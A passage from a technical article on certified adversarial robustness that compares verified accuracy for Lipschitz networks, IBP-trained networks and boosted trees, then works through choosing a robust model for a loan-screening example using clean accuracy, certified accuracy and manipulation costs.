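
CPL and AOL have almost the same accuracy at 36/255, but CPL is 7 points more accurate on clean images and AOL is 16 points more accurate at 108/255. The annealing loss has a similar but smaller effect, raising BRONet's accuracy at radii up to 36/255 and lowering it at the two larger radii.

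### Which cause explains the loss

Better verification could raise certified accuracy by at most the share of inputs that survive an attack but remain uncertified. Kaulen and colleagues retrained four CIFAR-10 networks with previously published settings and measured their accuracy under attack and their certified accuracy, using only fast verifiers for the certificates.

| ε | Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Largest possible proof loss |
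|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.4% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 4.3 points |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.0% | 68.8% | 50.1% | 18.7 points |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.0% | 36.9% | 33.6% | 3.3 points |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 38.1% | 32.3% | 5.7 points |

For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, complete verification added about 12 points, so most of the 18.7-point gap came from the fast verifiers. IBP has a much smaller gap, but its clean accuracy at 2/255 is 12.7 points lower. Making the network certifiable probably caused that loss too, as it did for the distilled students.

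The model family is a less likely explanation for networks. Béthune and colleagues proved that 1-Lipschitz functions can represent essentially any two-class decision boundary. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so it could fit even meaningless boundaries. This result doesn't extend to the ℓ∞ networks with limited weights, which fail on simple logical functions.

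For boosted trees, an exact verifier removes the gap between a model's actual robustness and the robustness that can be proved. Their low clean accuracy on photographs suggests that the model family is the cause, but this is an inference, because no experiment has changed the model family while keeping training and tuning the same.

Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separable, so the data are probably not the main obstacle on either benchmark. If the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than 16/255 apart, the ceiling on robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 is 100%. The remaining loss would then come from the difficulty of learning a robust boundary from a limited number of images. The ceiling can matter much more on tabular data, as in the blood donor example.

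### Choosing an operating point

Practitioners should choose the radius based on how much an attacker can change the inputs, before looking at the accuracies. Suppose loan applicants can overstate their income by $5,000 without the lender noticing. If a $100,000 income range is scaled to [0, 1], the radius for income is 0.05. Fields that the lender verifies get a radius of zero.

The next step is to compute the ceiling. Suppose the largest matching among 1,000 validation records contains 60 pairs, so the ceiling is 94%, and a constant classifier scores 60%. That gap leaves plenty of room for a useful model. If the ceiling were close to 60%, more training would be pointless, and the lender would have to verify incomes or use different features. Vos expects the ceiling to help with this kind of feature selection.

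The lender then trains trees and networks with many settings, including several training radii, and certifies them all on the validation records at the radius set by the threat. The table shows three models from each front and the cost of each for 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 manipulate their records. An error on an honest applicant costs $500, and a successful manipulation costs $5,000, $10,000 or $20,000. Every manipulated record without a correct certificate counts as a successful manipulation.

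| Model | Clean | Certified | Cost at $5,000 | Cost at $10,000 | Cost at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees A | 84% | 79% | $128,500 | $181,000 | **$286,000** |
| Trees B | 87% | 77% | $119,250 | **$176,750** | $291,750 |
| Trees C | 89% | 71% | $124,750 | $197,250 | $342,250 |
| Network A | 82% | 74% | $150,500 | $215,500 | $345,500 |
| Network B | 88% | 73% | $124,500 | $192,000 | $327,000 |
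| Network C | 92% | 69% | **$115,500** | $193,000 | $348,000 |

The fronts cross at a clean accuracy between 88% and 89%, with the trees certifying more inputs below that point and the network certifying more above it. Network C is cheapest when a successful manipulation costs less than about $5,900, Trees B is cheapest from there to $14,250, and Trees A is cheapest above that. Network A is never worth choosing, because Trees A and Trees B each match or beat it on both clean and certified accuracy.

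The calculation assumes that manipulated records are as easy to certify as the rest. If only future defaulters manipulate their records, the lender should use the certified accuracy for defaulters, which may be much lower than the average.

The networks' costs are also upper limits, because some uncertified records may be robust. Suppose Network C still gets 78% right under a strong attack. At $10,000 per manipulation, its true worst-case cost is then between $148,000 and $193,000, compared with $176,750 for Trees B from an exact verifier. The lender can't yet tell whether the network is the better choice. Running the network verifier longer on the undecided records could narrow the range enough to decide, but wouldn't change the trees' figure, which is already exact.

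Small differences between finalists may change when the models are retrained. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their Pareto fronts, some were worse than others on both clean and certified accuracy. The lender should therefore retrain the finalists several times, choose among them using the validation records, and use the test records only once, to evaluate the chosen model.
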